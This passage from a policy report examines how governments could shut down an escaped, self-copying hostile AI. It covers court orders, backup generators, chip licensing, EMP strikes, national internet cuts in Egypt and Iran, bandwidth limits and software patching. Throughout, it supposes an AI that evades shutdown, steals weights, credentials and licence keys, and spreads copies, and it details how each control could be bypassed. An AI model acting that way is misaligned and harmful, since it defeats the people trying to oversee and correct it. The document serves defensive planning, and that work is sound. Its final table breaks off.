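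Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms won't act. They consider cutting power from the grid a weak backstop at best. A court can order the operator to switch off both the grid supply and the backup generators, while a utility controls only the grid supply.

A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The applicant still needs a legal claim, evidence, and somebody to name in the order. In the white paper's example, the firm's own logs look clean, so the evidence would have to come from the victims, who may know that someone has broken in but not which machine is responsible. If the operator is out of reach or compromised and so can't be relied on to obey the order, officers have to go to the building with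 a technician who knows what to switch off.

Extra days would help a good deal, because lawyers could use them to collect statements from hospitals and find a judge, neither of which requires a new law. Colgan and colleagues are less hopeful about current policy proposals, including shutdown bills, because these focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks even who decides is dangerously unclear.

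A judge or governor would also have to consider who depends on the machines. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Each year, therefore, a shutdown would do more harm, and a careful official would want more evidence before ordering one.

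### Backup power

Data centres have batteries and generators to survive a power failure. Typically, the batteries take over at once and keep the machines going while the generators start. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In an emergency shutdown, backup power would also keep the AI running after the grid connection was cut.

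The US government has been making more use of data centres' backup generators. On 26 January 2026, during a winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed an order for PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which serves more than 67 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reports that the order allowed PJM to tell data centres and factories to switch on their backup generators, freeing electricity for households and hospitals. The property news site Bisnow describes similar authority for the Texas grid. Under these orders, data centres could stop drawing on the grid and run their generators for as long as necessary, without the usual limits on emissions and noise.

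A further order on 18 May let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort before or during the most serious level of energy emergency, when rolling blackouts may occur (Gibson Dunn, *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports another in October. The Department of Energy can therefore get data centres off the grid at short notice, but its procedure is designed to keep them running. It would need a different order, and perhaps a different law, to switch off the generators as well.

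Wright spoke of 35 gigawatts of idle backup generators, according to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. For scale, a power-company founder in Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* compares a one-gigawatt data centre to a city the size of Boston. Some AI sites also generate their own electricity all the time. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, one of the largest, has its own gas turbines.

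A data centre that stores two days' worth of diesel could keep the AI running for two days after a power cut, or longer if more diesel is delivered. Responders would therefore need to stop the fuel tankers as well as the electricity, and the AI would have two days to move elsewhere. A site with turbines supplied by a gas pipeline doesn't depend on stored fuel, so responders would also need the gas company to shut off its supply.

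This equipment sometimes breaks down. Malik reports that rapid swings in power demand at AI data centres have cracked turbines and snapped parts in smaller gas engines. According to one source, some of the cracked turbines were at Colossus. Some sites might therefore lose power much sooner than their designers intended, but responders can't count on it. The swings also strain the grid, because a load the size of a city appears and disappears within seconds. Disconnecting a gigawatt site all at once could do the same, so an engineer would prefer to do it in stages if there is time.

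### What a faster shutdown would need

Barnett and colleagues wrote about the equipment and records a government would need to stop dangerous AI work. They distinguish between restrictions on training models, on further training after the main run, and on inference, which means running a trained model. In an emergency, the controls on inference matter most, because an escaped AI has already been trained and a limit on the size of training runs would not stop it from running on a rented server.

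They also graded how ready each measure was. "High" means that there is no technological hurdle, "medium" that implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists. The table shows the grades most relevant to a shutdown.

| What a government needs | Possible measure | Readiness in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To know where the chips are | Track shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
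| | Inspect data centres regularly | High |
| | Gather AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| | Use chips that report their own location | Low |
| To monitor or limit their use | Install controls at data centres, such as kill switches for chips | High |
| | Build controls into the chips | Low |
| | Monitor with software | Low |
| | Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |
| To limit the spread of models | Restrict the release of dangerous open-weight models | High |
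| | Protect weights against theft | Medium |
| | Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

The measures that were ready depended on people with lists, keys and inspection rights. Most measures that would work automatically, or against an uncooperative owner, did not exist. The grades cover only the technology, so kill switches at data centres can be graded "high" even though Colgan and colleagues found that nobody has clear authority to order their use. Barnett and colleagues call the grades preliminary best estimates.

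A record of chip shipments would have helped with the search described earlier, because investigators would have started with a list of sites that could run a large model. They still wouldn't have known what each site was running. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon, since it gets harder as chips accumulate.

They list four kinds of measure for the emergency itself. Investigators would have to trace the AI to its hardware, for example through its internet addresses, but this could be effectively impossible. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could slow its spread by checking their customers' identities more strictly. Systems like stock markets and power grids need fail-safes, so that a failure in one part doesn't bring down the rest. Finally, shutdown measures of last resort would be needed if the AI had spread beyond data centres.

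One of their plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that world leaders won't act until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. The plan relies on shutdown tools being ready by then, and a delay of days or weeks is too short to develop most of the automatic ones in the table.

### Chips that need a licence to run

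Shutting down a chip usually requires finding it first. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips run only with a valid operating licence and stop when it expires, according to Axios. A government could then shut down a stolen or smuggled chip by refusing to renew its licence, even without knowing where the chip was.

Shorter licences shut the chips down faster. If each licence lasts 30 days, with expiry dates spread evenly over the month, about 77% of the chips are still running a week after the authority stops renewing. In the invented example of copies that double, detection took three days and the decision two, which leaves 23 days of the 28-day window that the defences created. A licence could last no longer than that if it had to expire inside the window. In the seven-day window without defences, the limit would be two days. But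 with very short licences, a failure at the licensing office could halt a hospital's computers by the next morning.

Chips are convenient to control. A paper by academics and people from AI companies, quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, calls AI computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and notes that very few companies supply it. The licensing authority would probably get the most from this by renewing licences only for owners who could show what they were running. A hidden copy would then lose its chips even if nobody found it. But owners would need a trustworthy way to prove what was on their machines, and Barnett and colleagues rated both chip-based and software monitoring methods as low.

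Sources differ somewhat on how much of the technology exists. Axios reports that versions of it already do, but that the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into chips their lowest grade. These assessments could both be right, because controls that stop an ordinary customer are far weaker than those needed to withstand a state or a capable AI that has the chip.

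Old chips are another problem. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip required a licence throughout those two years, about 90% of the computing power would be under control by the end. The other 10% would equal the whole world's supply at the start, which is plenty for an escaped model. All the countries that have the chips would also have to agree on the mechanism, or the AI could look for machines in those that hadn't.

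The licensing system would be a target. An AI that stole the secret keys used to sign licences could renew its own, and might refuse to renew those of the people fighting it. The keys would need to be better protected than the weights the AI had already stolen were.

### Open-weight models and personal computers

All of these measures work best against a large closed model in a data centre and are much weaker against a model that anyone can download. The developer can't shut down a downloadable model, because the copies run on other people's machines. If engineers erase one copy, the AI or a human helper can download the same weights again. But if the hostile behaviour came from later training, or from instructions and memories stored elsewhere, the public file may be harmless on its own, and responders could still win by deleting the altered version.

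How easily a model can be shut down depends heavily on its size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised chips. Such servers are expensive and mostly in data centres, so a cloud provider or an operator can still switch them off even if the weights are public. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. In Anthropic's tests on household devices, models of that size struggled to complete the whole sequence of copying themselves.

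If better small models do learn to spread this way, each machine's owner will have to switch it off. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and office networks as well as in data centres, and that people would have to find all of it first. California officials acknowledge in their November 2026 report on emergency shutdowns that models already on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

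A utility could black out a region, but that would be a very poor way to stop a swarm. If 100,000 home computers were running copies in a region with ten million households, the blackout would cut power to about a hundred households for every infected computer. Laptops would keep running on battery for a few hours, and some buildings have generators. The other infected computers would stop, but the file would still be on their disks, and many would run it again when the power returned.

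Barnett and colleagues do not know whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely over personal computers. They hope governments could leave personal computers out of any monitoring scheme, but think this might change if sufficiently advanced models had already spread. For an emergency, they suggest research into partial shutdowns of the grid, cyber weapons and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

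### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The extreme version is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power lines below. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines this along with shutting down the global internet and using defensive AI. Vermeer chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice.

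Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the US government. He excludes local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He also excludes conventional strikes on power stations or computing sites because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. His doubts about the options he does consider therefore don't show that local shutdowns would fail.

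The pulse's first component, E1, is the most useful for this purpose. It arrives very fast and creates high voltages in wires. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and perhaps destroy the small components attached to it. Larger bombs do not raise this peak much. Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. Metal siding without windows cuts the field to a tenth, leaving about 50 volts across the same wire.

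A single explosion covers less ground than people might expect. To reach peak strength, the bomb has to go off less than about 100 kilometres up. The pulse may then affect more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer uses that smaller area for his estimate. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so a tenth of it is 15 million, and

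15,000,000 km² / 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

He calls this an extreme notional example, and fewer explosions would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough. By the same method, covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. They could not all happen at once, because each one disturbs the atmosphere, which has to recover before the next. Nobody knows how long that takes, so an AI spread over several continents might have time to react after the first explosion.

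Vermeer argues that the plan would make sense only if four assumptions held.

1. The pulse would have to do enough damage to electronics on the ground. Shielding, the position of each device and built-in protection against static electricity all affect the result, and he thinks nobody can know it without setting off a real weapon.
2. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and a way to deliver them. He thinks it could manage a fairly small number of targets, such as all the data centres in one country, but a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions.
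3. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people would have wrecked their own power and communications for very little.
4. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. Without some agreement beforehand, the attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the effect has to be global. The first two also conflict. The United States is most likely to have enough weapons if it targets only data centres, but he suspects that those buildings shield their contents particularly well. The pulse might damage power lines more than chips, in which case data centres with working generators could keep running while the cities around them lost power.

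If responders can identify specific targets, Vermeer thinks they would do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. If they can't, they would need to warn other nuclear powers before the first launch and convince them that the missiles were not aimed at them. Those talks would use up part of the delay, and an AI reading the governments' messages could use that time to move copies of itself into shielded buildings.

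## Cutting network connections

Responders who can't switch off a hostile AI's machines may still be able to cut the links between them. A copy without a connection can't send its weights to another computer, exchange plans with other copies or break into a company in another country. It can still run, though, so cutting connections contains an AI without eradicating it.

### Isolation at four scales

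Isolating part of a network means stopping traffic between that part and everything outside it. The part may be a single machine, a building, an organisation or a country. At the largest scale, isolation means that networks all over the world stop passing traffic to one another.

| What responders isolate | What a hostile AI loses | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One machine | Contact with every other copy and every distant victim | Whatever is on the machine or wired to it, such as a pump or a robot |
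| One organisation or facility | Copies and victims outside | All the machines inside, which can still exchange files and messages |
| One country | Copies, victims and rented computers abroad | The domestic network, and all the copies in other countries |
| The whole internet | Most long-distance contact | Every copy already in place, local networks, and some private and satellite links |

A technician can isolate one machine in a minute by pulling out its network cable and removing its wireless card. A software command is less reliable, because an AI that controls the operating system could make the connection look closed when it is open. A whole organisation is harder to isolate, because it usually has links its staff have forgotten, such as a supplier's maintenance line or a phone that shares its mobile connection, and the AI can stay connected through any one of them.

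The effect of isolation also depends on how much computing hardware is inside the boundary. A copy alone on an isolated laptop can do very little, but an isolated data centre with thousands of AI chips could hold many copies working together at full speed. Isolating the data centre would mainly give the operator time to switch off the power.

Gruetzemacher puts isolating a single system or facility in the mildest of his three classes of response, and dividing up a national network in the middle one. He also argues that an automatic circuit breaker should cut the connection if someone tampers with it. This would prevent an AI from sabotaging the breaker to stay online, but an AI could also exploit the rule to disconnect a hospital. The rule is therefore safest in places that can work without a connection for a while.

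### How the internet is joined together

The internet is a collection of separate networks, roughly 200,000 by Vermeer's count, each run by a company, university or government. Data travels between them in small packets, each carrying the numerical address of its destination. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can deliver to. The neighbours pass these announcements on, so that each network has a record of where to send a packet next. A small group of very large backbone providers connects the other networks.

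People use names, such as a company's web address, and computers look up the matching number in a shared directory called the domain name system. Thirteen root servers at the top of this directory direct computers to the right part of it. Twelve organisations run these servers and keep nearly 2,000 copies of them around the world.

The networks also have to connect physically, and many do so at internet exchange points, which are buildings where companies link their equipment. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents.

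### Shutting down the whole internet

Vermeer considers how the United States might attempt a global internet shutdown through routing, domain names or physical connections, and sets out the conditions each would need to work.

If all the backbone providers stopped announcing their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To make this happen, the US government would have to control almost all of these companies simultaneously, although most are probably based abroad and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. The companies would also have to be able to stop quickly when ordered. The AI would have to be unable to set up its own fast routes through smaller and private networks, which is the condition Vermeer doubts most. Monitoring systems that automatically repair routing faults would probably also counteract the shutdown. If only the American companies obeyed,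 the main effect might be to isolate the United States from the rest of the world.

Vermeer thinks the directory of names may be easier to shut down, because nine of the twelve root-server operators have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The US government would still need all twelve to cooperate. Even then, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many other computers store copies of the directory. The plan's weakest point is its assumption that the AI needs names. Names exist for people's convenience, and a capable AI could keep a list of numerical addresses instead. After a day, the shutdown might therefore make it harder for the engineers fighting the AI to find one another than for the AI's copies to do so.

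A physical shutdown would be harder to evade but much harder to carry out. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to disconnect equipment, and nearly every country would have to agree. Vermeer considers a full physical disconnection impossible to complete quickly enough to be useful.

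Traffic is very unevenly spread, however. Vermeer estimates that disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and the most important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of it. Other links hardly matter globally. The cable segments through the Strait of Hormuz, for example, carry less than 1% of international bandwidth, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*. But companies also have private connections that bypass the public exchanges, and satellites bypass the cables, so Vermeer expects that even losing every exchange would slow global traffic without stopping it. The share of traffic lost is also a poor measure of success, because copies of an AI could coordinate through short messages that need almost no capacity.

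All three plans would leave the AI running wherever it already was. People would then have to organise its removal on every continent without the internet.

### National shutdowns in Egypt and Iran

Several governments have cut their own countries off from the internet, usually to suppress protests, but none has shut down the whole internet. Egypt cut itself off in January 2011, when more than 20 million people there were online (Physics Today's summary, *How the Mubarak government caused an internet blackout in Egypt* (2011)). Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, summarises measurements showing that about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible blocks of addresses disappeared from the world's routing tables within 20 minutes. According to the Stimson Center, the authorities appear to have told the country's four main providers to disconnect together.

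Iran cut its network connections twice in 2026, first during protests in January and again when war with the United States and Israel began at the end of February. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs the first shutdown from public monitoring data. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) uses measurements of both shutdowns taken from outside the country. The table combines their findings with reports of the costs.

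| | Egypt, 2011 | Iran, January 2026 | Iran, February to May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to take effect | About 20 minutes | Just over two hours | About a day to reach 1% of normal connectivity |
| Duration | Five and a half days | 10 to 20 days, depending on what counts as restored | 86 to 88 days, depending on the starting date |
| What stayed connected | The stock exchange and two national banks, for nearly four days | Very little at first, even inside Iran; approved users later | Iranian websites at times, some state and mobile infrastructure, and a privileged minority |
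| Cost | About $18 million a day | Traffic at first returned to only a quarter of its earlier level | Tens of millions of dollars a day |

These cases show that a government can cut off a whole country within hours if it controls the few points through which foreign traffic passes. Iran's state telecoms company runs a central gateway that carries most of the country's international traffic. The state had also spent years building a domestic network that could work without international connections. A country with many independent international links and no such network would need far more companies to cooperate, and it would lose more services when they did.

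Both governments made exceptions. Egypt initially spared Noor Group, the provider that served the stock exchange. An expert interviewed by *Scientific American* could only guess whether Noor had ignored the order or had permission to stay online. Eubanks (2011), in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, told other network engineers on 31 January that Noor had gone down too. In Iran, a small privileged group has long had "white SIM cards" that give unrestricted access. A government fighting a hostile AI would want exceptions for hospitals, banks and the response itself, and an AI that had broken into any of these would keep its connection.

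Other connections survived by accident. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 98% of the routes they observed to ArvanCloud, an Iranian hosting company, ran through access points abroad, so the gateway never blocked them. Five of another company's 15 address blocks used a foreign content delivery network, and the gateway couldn't block them without disrupting that network's other customers.

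People also connected by satellite. Aceto and colleagues cite reports that civil rights groups had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022. The government jammed the signals, causing up to 80% data loss in some areas but little trouble in others. In September 2026, an Iranian deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*).

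There is also weaker evidence that small messages got through. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity recovered from about 20% of its usual level to more than 75%, while internet traffic stayed below 1% of normal for most of the period. The data can't show who was making the transactions or how. If the figures are right, though, cutting traffic by 99% may reduce what people, or an AI, can do over the network by less than that.

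It was hard to tell from outside whether the cuts were working. Egypt had withdrawn its route announcements, so anyone watching the routing tables could see the country disappear. In 2026, Iran kept announcing between 80% and 88% of its address blocks and discarded the packets when they arrived, so the routing tables looked almost normal. Counts of visible computers were misleading too. The number rose sevenfold between early April and mid-May, which looked like a partial recovery, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that equipment at the gateway was sending false replies for computers that didn't exist. Responders would need several independent measurements before concluding that an AI was cut off.

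### How long a country can bear it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that five days offline cost Egypt about $90 million. The blocked services made up about 3 to 4% of the economy, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The OECD warned that the long-term damage might be greater, since foreign companies would no longer trust the networks. Far more of daily life depends on the internet now than in 2011, so a similar cut today would probably do much more harm.

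Iran's shutdown lasted long enough for the costs to accumulate. VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* reports that the government had acknowledged that many online businesses couldn't survive more than three weeks offline. When the president ordered access restored in May, a court halted the order and the Revolutionary Guard opposed it because of continuing security threats. Access returned only partly, and the government was still slowing connections months later. With a hostile AI, a dispute over restoring access would be even harder to settle, because nobody could be sure that every copy of it was gone.

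The government had also cut Iran's international traffic by about 90% in June 2025, saying this was to deter Israeli cyberattacks. This is the nearest precedent for a national cut as a defence against intruders, but outsiders can't tell how many attacks it prevented. Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice-president, said in September 2026 that such cuts had harmed the economy more than they had helped in war or against protests, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert*. He compared them to closing a whole motorway because of one offending vehicle.

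Aref is a reformist and was arguing against censorship in general. He also said that software for evading blocks had defeated state control, but that applies more to everyday filtering than to a full cut. Aceto and colleagues found that no tool relying on an ordinary Iranian connection could work during the January shutdown. The cut was effective against people while it lasted, but it was expensive and the government couldn't keep it up indefinitely. Two or three weeks seems a reasonable upper limit for planning, and a democratic government might get much less.

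### The network that defenders need

Defenders use the same network as the AI. They need it to send out software fixes, manage distant equipment and compare evidence with other organisations, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. A total shutdown would slow all of this, and the AI might have prepared for it while the defenders had not. If most of the hostile copies can keep working alone, cutting the network could hinder the defenders more than the AI.

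The objection is weak against isolating one machine or one building, because everyone else stays online. Engineers can bring fixes in on a storage drive, and other organisations can still receive warnings. The objection is much stronger against a national cut, and it seems close to decisive against a global one. People would have to carry fixes to millions of machines by hand, and governments would have to coordinate the search for remaining copies without the systems they normally use.

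A government could reduce the disruption from a national cut by approving a short list of essential connections in advance. Iran tried something similar for businesses after its January shutdown. Under a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants had to prove their identity in person, register fixed internet addresses and promise in writing not to misuse their access. A defensive version might let update servers send fixes to hospitals and power companies but block most traffic in the other direction. The list would have to be short because approved accounts would be obvious targets, and the July agents showed how readily an AI can steal credentials.

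Preparing emergency communications can also reduce the disruption from cutting network connections, by giving responders a separate way to talk when the ordinary network is down or they can't trust it. They might use radios, satellite phones or dedicated lines between a few control rooms. It isn't safe to rely on ordinary landlines, which provided only limited and intermittent service in Iran in January 2026.

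Iran also shows why people should choose and test these tools beforehand. Between 8 and 10 January, people downloaded Noghteha, an app that passes messages directly between nearby phones, more than 72,000 times. Neither Noghteha nor Bitchat, the app it was based on, had been through an independent security audit, and reviewers had already found serious flaws in Bitchat. Responders who picked such an app in a hurry might let the AI read their plans. They would also need a way to confirm who was speaking, such as code phrases agreed in person, because an AI can imitate a familiar voice.

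Emergency links can carry decisions but not much else. A 500-megabyte software fix would take more than four and a half days to arrive over a slow radio link of 10 kilobits a second. Power stations and hospitals would therefore need clean copies of their essential software on site before any shutdown. With that preparation, local isolation would do fairly little harm, and a national cut of a few days might be tolerable. Vermeer also prefers local, regional and national responses that partners have planned together to a single global action.

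### Slowing the network without cutting it

Partial disruption is a more promising use of the delay than total shutdown. Responders might block a few routes, disconnect one cloud provider's region or limit the speed of large transfers. Gruetzemacher argues that network disruption can be worthwhile even if it is incomplete, although he expects an AI to keep spreading somewhere in the world.

A speed limit hinders some of an AI's activities much more than others, because the amount of data they need varies widely. The table compares an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second with one that a provider has slowed to a hundredth of that speed.

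| What someone sends | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 500 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Weights of a 30-billion-parameter model | 15 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| A large software fix | 0.5 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| A page of instructions | 5 kilobytes | Almost instant | Almost instant |

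In the earlier invented example, the AI doubled its copies every 12 hours and the window lasted seven days. Suppose copying the large model's weights took 67 minutes of each doubling. With the speed limit, each doubling would take about five days, and the window would grow to about 71 days. For the smaller model, the window would grow to only about nine days. The limit would hardly slow defenders sending out a fix, because a fix is much smaller than either model.

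The speed limit would do almost nothing to stop copies coordinating, and little to stop them breaking into other systems. It might even affect people more than machines. Before Iran's full shutdown in January, the share of web traffic from automated programs rose. Aceto and colleagues link this to unreliable, possibly deliberately slowed connections, which frustrate people but have much less effect on software.

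An AI could also get round the limit. Copies inside one data centre could still exchange weights at full speed. The AI could split a file and send the pieces through many connections at once. If it were based on an open-weight model, it might find the public weights already stored nearby and need to send only its own small changes. Slowing the network would therefore work best against a large, closed model that had recently escaped and had few machines to send from.

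This limit has a practical advantage over the other network measures because each internet or cloud provider could apply it to its own customers without waiting for a worldwide agreement. A false alarm would delay backups and spoil some video calls, but payments and ordinary messages would continue. Providers could therefore reasonably impose the limit on weak evidence and lift it after a few days if they found nothing. But if only some providers took part, an AI could move its traffic to the others, so the large providers would need to agree beforehand on a shared signal to start.

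## Patching software flaws

A flaw in a machine's software is often the easiest way for a hostile AI to get in. A patch is a small change to a program that removes such a flaw. It reduces the number of machines the AI can spread to, but does nothing about copies that are already running. It protects a machine only after somebody installs it there, and installation is usually the slowest step.

### From discovery to protection

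When a free program that thousands of companies use to let staff log in from home has a flaw, somebody has to find it. The program's maintainers, who may be volunteers, have to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and release it. Each company then has to install the new version on every affected machine.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. Tyler Nighswander of the security company Theori told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that reviews that once took several people six months now take an AI hours. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong in cyber security. Within about a month, the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

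People still have to check these findings. When Anthropic scanned open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were both real and serious. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more fixes, because finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, but it also said the maintainers were overloaded.

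A model can write a fix in under an hour. Testing it is harder, because a fix that removes the flaw can break something else. A hospital or power company also has to try the fix on its own equipment, and may have to wait until scheduled maintenance to restart its machines. Software companies also follow schedules, such as Microsoft's, which releases most fixes on the second Tuesday of each month but allows exceptions in emergencies.

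Organisations are getting slower at installing patches. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, according to figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time to finish rose to 43 days, which presumably leaves out the flaws that nobody finished fixing. The report draws on an unusually large dataset, with more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Health care may be much slower than other sectors. A US health research official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* gave an average patching time of 491 days, against 60 to 90 elsewhere.

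These delays limit how much AI can help. If finding a flaw takes one day, fixing it 14 and installing the fix 43, the total is 58 days. If AI cuts the fixing time to an hour, the total is still about 44 days, which is longer than the 28-day window in the invented example of copies that double.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a self-copying program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. It spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept for its own use. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's stolen attack code on 14 April. By the time of the attack, users of any version of Windows that Microsoft still supported only had to install the fix.

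The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes how WannaCry affected England's health service, the NHS. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, its technology body, told hospitals to install the fix. It couldn't force them to, and nobody at national level knew which hospitals had. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 of the 236 hospital trusts, and none of the 88 had passed. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

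Old equipment was only a small part of the problem. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Some of this equipment was MRI scanners that only the manufacturers could update, but hospitals could have protected the scanners by disconnecting them from the network. Microsoft had written a fix for XP in February, but until the day after the attack it gave it only to customers who paid for extra support.

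The defenders then gained some time by luck. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got a reply. A security researcher registered the address on the first day, a Friday, so newly infected machines no longer locked. NHS staff worked through the weekend to repair systems and prevent a fresh wave on Monday. National officials asked every trust to confirm by midnight on Friday that it had installed the fix, though many trusts had no working email. The defenders probably achieved more that weekend than in the two months before it, because everyone could now see the danger and officials were checking.

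A version without the web address appeared within days, and a hostile AI would be unlikely to include such an off switch. In August 2018, about 17 months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw, a variant still spread to 10,000 machines at the chip manufacturer TSMC.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition to see how much of this work AI systems could do without people. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *SoK*. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in code from 24 open-source projects, modelling most of them on real past flaws. The teams' systems then ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A correct patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to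 two. Late answers earned less, and teams lost points for inaccuracy.

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average time to submit a patch was 45 minutes. The systems also found real flaws the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

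The average cost was $152 per completed task, but tasks included proving a flaw or judging someone else's report as well as patching. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the teams patched. The cost of a patch lies between $152 and $8,300, since the higher figure covers seven teams searching the same code.

Some patches that looked correct were wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI agents on the same flaws and had experts review the patches. Of those that passed every automatic test, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were faulty. For the two highest-scoring systems in the final, the figure was 16 to 21%. One patch stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. A similar mistake in a power station's software could cause the outage the patch was meant to prevent.

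The systems were also unreliable. Three of the seven largely stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that one enormous program had filled the disks of two of them. In an emergency, engineers would have to watch such systems and restart them.

Teams in the competition had to submit patches but didn't have to install them. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 real projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports, but one of them, Theori, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators couldn't get permission to use the tools, and many have custom-built equipment on which patches are hard to test or impossible to install.

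### Early access for defenders

Glasswing is based on the idea that defenders should have the strongest models before attackers do. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also gives vetted defenders access to its cyber models. OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers (OpenAI's *Daybreak*). In August 2026 the company began offering its models through more security firms (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)).

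Both programmes have published results for open-source software. The Glasswing figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which compared Anthropic's public records after nearly five months.

| | Glasswing | Daybreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
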